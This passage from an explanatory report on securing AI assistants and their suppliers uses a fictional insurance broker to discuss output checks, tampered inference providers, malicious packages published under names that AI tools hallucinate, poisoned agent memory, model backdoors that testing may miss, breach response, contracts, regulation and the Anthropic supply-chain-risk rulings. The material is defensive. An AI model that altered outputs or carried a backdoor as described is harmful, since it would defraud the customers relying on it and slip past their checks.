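Larkfield should treat the assistant's output like a message from a stranger. The output may be correct, but nothing should happen merely because the assistant wrote it. Fixed rules on Larkfield's own server are safer than a review by a second model, which an attacker at the vendor could also alter. Larkfield's email program could use this rule:

```text
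send the email if
    the recipient is on this client's record
    and every attachment belongs to this client
    and this employee has sent fewer than 20 such emails this hour
otherwise
    hold the email for a person to check
```

The program must get the client's record from a database that the assistant cannot change. Otherwise an attacker could add an address to the record and then send the email.

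A similar rule would have caught the altered invoice summary. Before anyone pays, a program searches Larkfield's own copy of the invoice for each account number in the summary. The account ending in 9026 does not appear there, so the program stops the payment. The payment system then compares the account number with the one Larkfield last used for this contractor. A new contractor has no earlier account number, so an employee calls the firm, using a phone number from a source other than the invoice.

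These rules can check addresses, amounts and account numbers but not meaning. An attacker could still leave the flood exclusion out of a policy summary sent to the right client, and the summary would pass every rule.

Programmers need different rules. Lee describes a campaign called Phantom Raven, in which attackers noticed that AI coding tools sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, then published malicious packages under those names. A coding agent restricted to an approved list of packages would not install them. Running the agent on a machine without valuable credentials limits the harm if one gets through.

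No single control catches every attack. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, memory and tools, and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes the layers are separate, and real attacks often cross them, but it explains why a prompt filter would not catch a false entry already in the agent's memory.

### What human approval can catch

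Many products ask a person to approve an action before it is carried out. Approval helps only if that person can compare the action with a source the attacker has not tampered with.

If the workspace shows "Pay £18,400 to the account ending 9026", an approver who has seen only the summary has no reason to object. Someone who controls the workspace vendor's software could even show the approver an account ending 4471 while submitting the one ending 9026. Larkfield's own payment system should display the payment details it is about to use next to the original invoice.

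Approvers also need few enough cases that they can read each one. Suppose the assistant sends 200 emails a day and nearly all are correct. A person who has to approve every email will probably start clicking without reading. If the rule above holds only ten for approval, that person can open the file for each.

### Running the model in-house

Larkfield could replace the workspace with software that runs an open model on its own machines. No inference provider would then receive its prompts, so a break-in like the one at Fireworks would not expose them. Larkfield would still depend on the model file and the serving software, and would have to install security fixes and watch for intruders itself. A 300-person insurance broker may do that worse than a specialist provider, as the many open Ollama servers suggest.

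A large customer can get a closed model on similar terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the US Defense Department used Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change the model or shut it down after delivery. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies tested before use.

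This arrangement protects the customer from someone who breaks into Anthropic after delivery, but not from a backdoor already in the weights, which the tests might miss. The cloud companies also remain part of the supply chain.

### Adding a second provider

A second inference provider keeps the assistant working when the first one fails, but it gives intruders another place to steal from. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of a breach in a year and the two chances are independent. The chance that at least one suffers a breach is then 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). The effect on Larkfield depends on how its vendor uses the second provider:

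| Use of the second provider | Effect on stolen data | Effect on altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standby, with no data until needed | Almost none while the first provider works | None |
| Half of all requests | More likely to lose something, but each theft takes about half as much | An intruder at one provider can alter about half the answers |
| Every request, to compare the answers | Either breach exposes everything | A changed account number would show up as a disagreement |

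A standby provider is the best choice for most customers. Comparing two providers' answers could reveal tampering at one of them, but a customer can also detect it by searching the original invoice for the account number, without sending the invoice to anyone else. Two providers may also run copies of the same poisoned model and return the same wrong number.

### What to do after a vendor reports a breach

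Suppose the workspace vendor tells Larkfield that an intruder had control of its inference provider's serving software for 12 working days. Larkfield should respond in this order:

1. **Disconnect.** Switch off the assistant and block its connection to Larkfield's email program, but save all logs and ask both vendors to preserve theirs.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the tokens as well as changing passwords. Then search the exposed prompts for passwords and keys, and replace those too.
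3. **Identify affected requests.** At 600 a day, there are 7,200. Add a margin on each side, because a vendor's first dates are often wrong.
4. **Review what the assistant produced.** Check the documents it wrote, the messages it sent and the decisions people based on its answers.

Notion had deleted its data at Fireworks before learning that customer data might be involved, so it had to wait for a copy from Fireworks. Deleting the data was a sensible way to prevent more theft, but a customer should save its own copy first. Notion also switched off the Insights feature and let affected customers review the exposed chats inside their workspaces.

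Notion's advisory does not suggest checking what the assistant had written, which is reasonable when the evidence points only to data being copied. But if an intruder could change the assistant's answers, or the vendor cannot rule it out, the first three steps do not repair the damage. For example, cancelling a token does not correct a false account number that the assistant wrote on Larkfield's page of approved suppliers.

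Nobody at Larkfield could reread 7,200 answers carefully, so the order of the review matters. Payments and changes to bank details come first, because a bank may be able to recall a recent transfer. The emails sent to clients, about 2,400 at 200 a day, come next, starting with those that state a settlement figure or describe cover. A program can compare the numbers in each email with the original documents, but a person has to look for omissions.

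Larkfield should then restore any shared page that the assistant edited to its last version before the break-in, delete memory entries from the same period, and check later answers that relied on those pages. There is little published research to guide this cleanup. Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer an attack targets and how long it takes to unfold, and found no published defence for attacks on an agent's suppliers that unfold across several conversations. One person did the sorting, and the survey left out most defences that companies use without publishing them.

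### What contracts can and cannot do

Any promise about the inference provider has to be in Larkfield's contract with the workspace vendor. Four terms matter most:

| Subject | A useful term | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Names every feature, log and subcontractor that the deletion promise covers | Larkfield can't verify deletion, and an intruder can copy prompts as they arrive |
| Notice | The vendor reports a suspected breach within a fixed number of hours, and says what the intruder could read and change | The vendor may not yet know, or may itself be waiting for a supplier |
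| Subcontractors | The vendor lists them, announces changes in advance and imposes the same terms on them | A subcontractor may forward requests secretly |
| Audit | Larkfield or an independent expert may inspect records and controls | Small customers usually get a summary report, which describes one period in the past |

A retention term that lists the features it covers would help avoid gaps like the one in Notion's case. The vendor should notify customers as soon as it suspects a security incident, since waiting for certainty may delay notice by a week.

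Deleting everything quickly also destroys evidence of tampering. The provider could instead keep a hash of each answer after deleting the text. Larkfield could then check the answer it received against the hash. This would expose changes made after the provider calculated the hash, but not earlier ones.

A contract may entitle Larkfield to compensation, but vendors often cap it at a year's fees, which could be far less than one misdirected payment.

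### Who has which legal duty

Several laws require companies to manage these risks, though they place the duty on different firms:

| Law | Who has the duty | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Manage technology suppliers and put security terms in their contracts | Since 17 January 2025 |
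| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Protect the system against tampering, including poisoned data and models | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing on information and technical access | Same dates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and serious incidents; build secure products | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
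| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | Disclose a serious incident within four business days of judging it material | Since December 2023 for most companies |
| New York financial regulation | Firms the state licenses, including insurance brokers | Set security requirements for vendors and report certain incidents within 72 hours | In force |

DORA is the most useful regulation for a company in Larkfield's position. It exempts small and medium-sized insurance brokers, but an EU broker with 300 staff would be too large to qualify. The broker would remain fully responsible for meeting its obligations even if a vendor failed. It would have to keep a register of its technology contracts and, for important functions, have audit rights and a plan for leaving the vendor. It would also have to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24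 hours after discovering it.

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing the threat of altered answers, because it covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's outputs. It applies only to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for pricing individuals' health insurance but not an assistant that summarises flood claims. The EU has also postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. National regulators gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but they cannot enforce Article 15 before it applies.

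Larkfield could unexpectedly take on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens when a company changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If Larkfield began using its assistant to price health insurance in the EU, it would have to meet Article 15 itself. The workspace vendor would then have to supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

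The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its parts. A 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of parts. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. This exemption would cover much serving software, but it excludes general-purpose AI models.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as a desktop application and the online services it needs to work. It generally excludes services that run only on the vendor's servers, so it may not apply directly to an inference provider. Makers of covered products must check the outside components they use and give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product.

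The US has no single equivalent. Every state has a breach-notification law, and these typically require a vendor that loses personal data to tell the company that owns the data, which must then tell the people affected. These laws cover stolen data, so they may not apply if an intruder changes a model's answers without taking data. The federal Safeguards Rule requires many financial firms outside banking to choose vendors with adequate security and reassess them periodically.

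### The US government's "supply-chain risk" label

US officials can also designate a vendor a supply-chain risk, which bars it from certain government work. They can do this even if no one has breached the vendor. Under one of the two laws involved, the test is whether an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced this designation for Anthropic. The company had refused to drop two contract terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. A Defense Department memo warned that Anthropic could alter or disable the model during military operations, and that the model might contain backdoors.

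Two courts have reached opposite results, each under a different law:

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Main reasoning | The government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, and Anthropic did not meet the definition | Weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility |

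The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. It also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that the court cancelled the designation made under Section 3252.

The appeals court upheld the other action, which labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". A developer could in principle manipulate a model before delivering it, and backdoor research suggests that testing might not reveal the change. But this is true of every developer, and neither ruling identifies any evidence that Anthropic had tampered with Claude.

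The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Hegseth had first announced a ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later told the California court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-defence work.

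On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

For an ordinary customer, the case matters mainly because it shows how a company could lose access to a model. In March, the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A company that depends on one model could face a similar deadline without any breach, and would need the same exit plan as it would after a breach.
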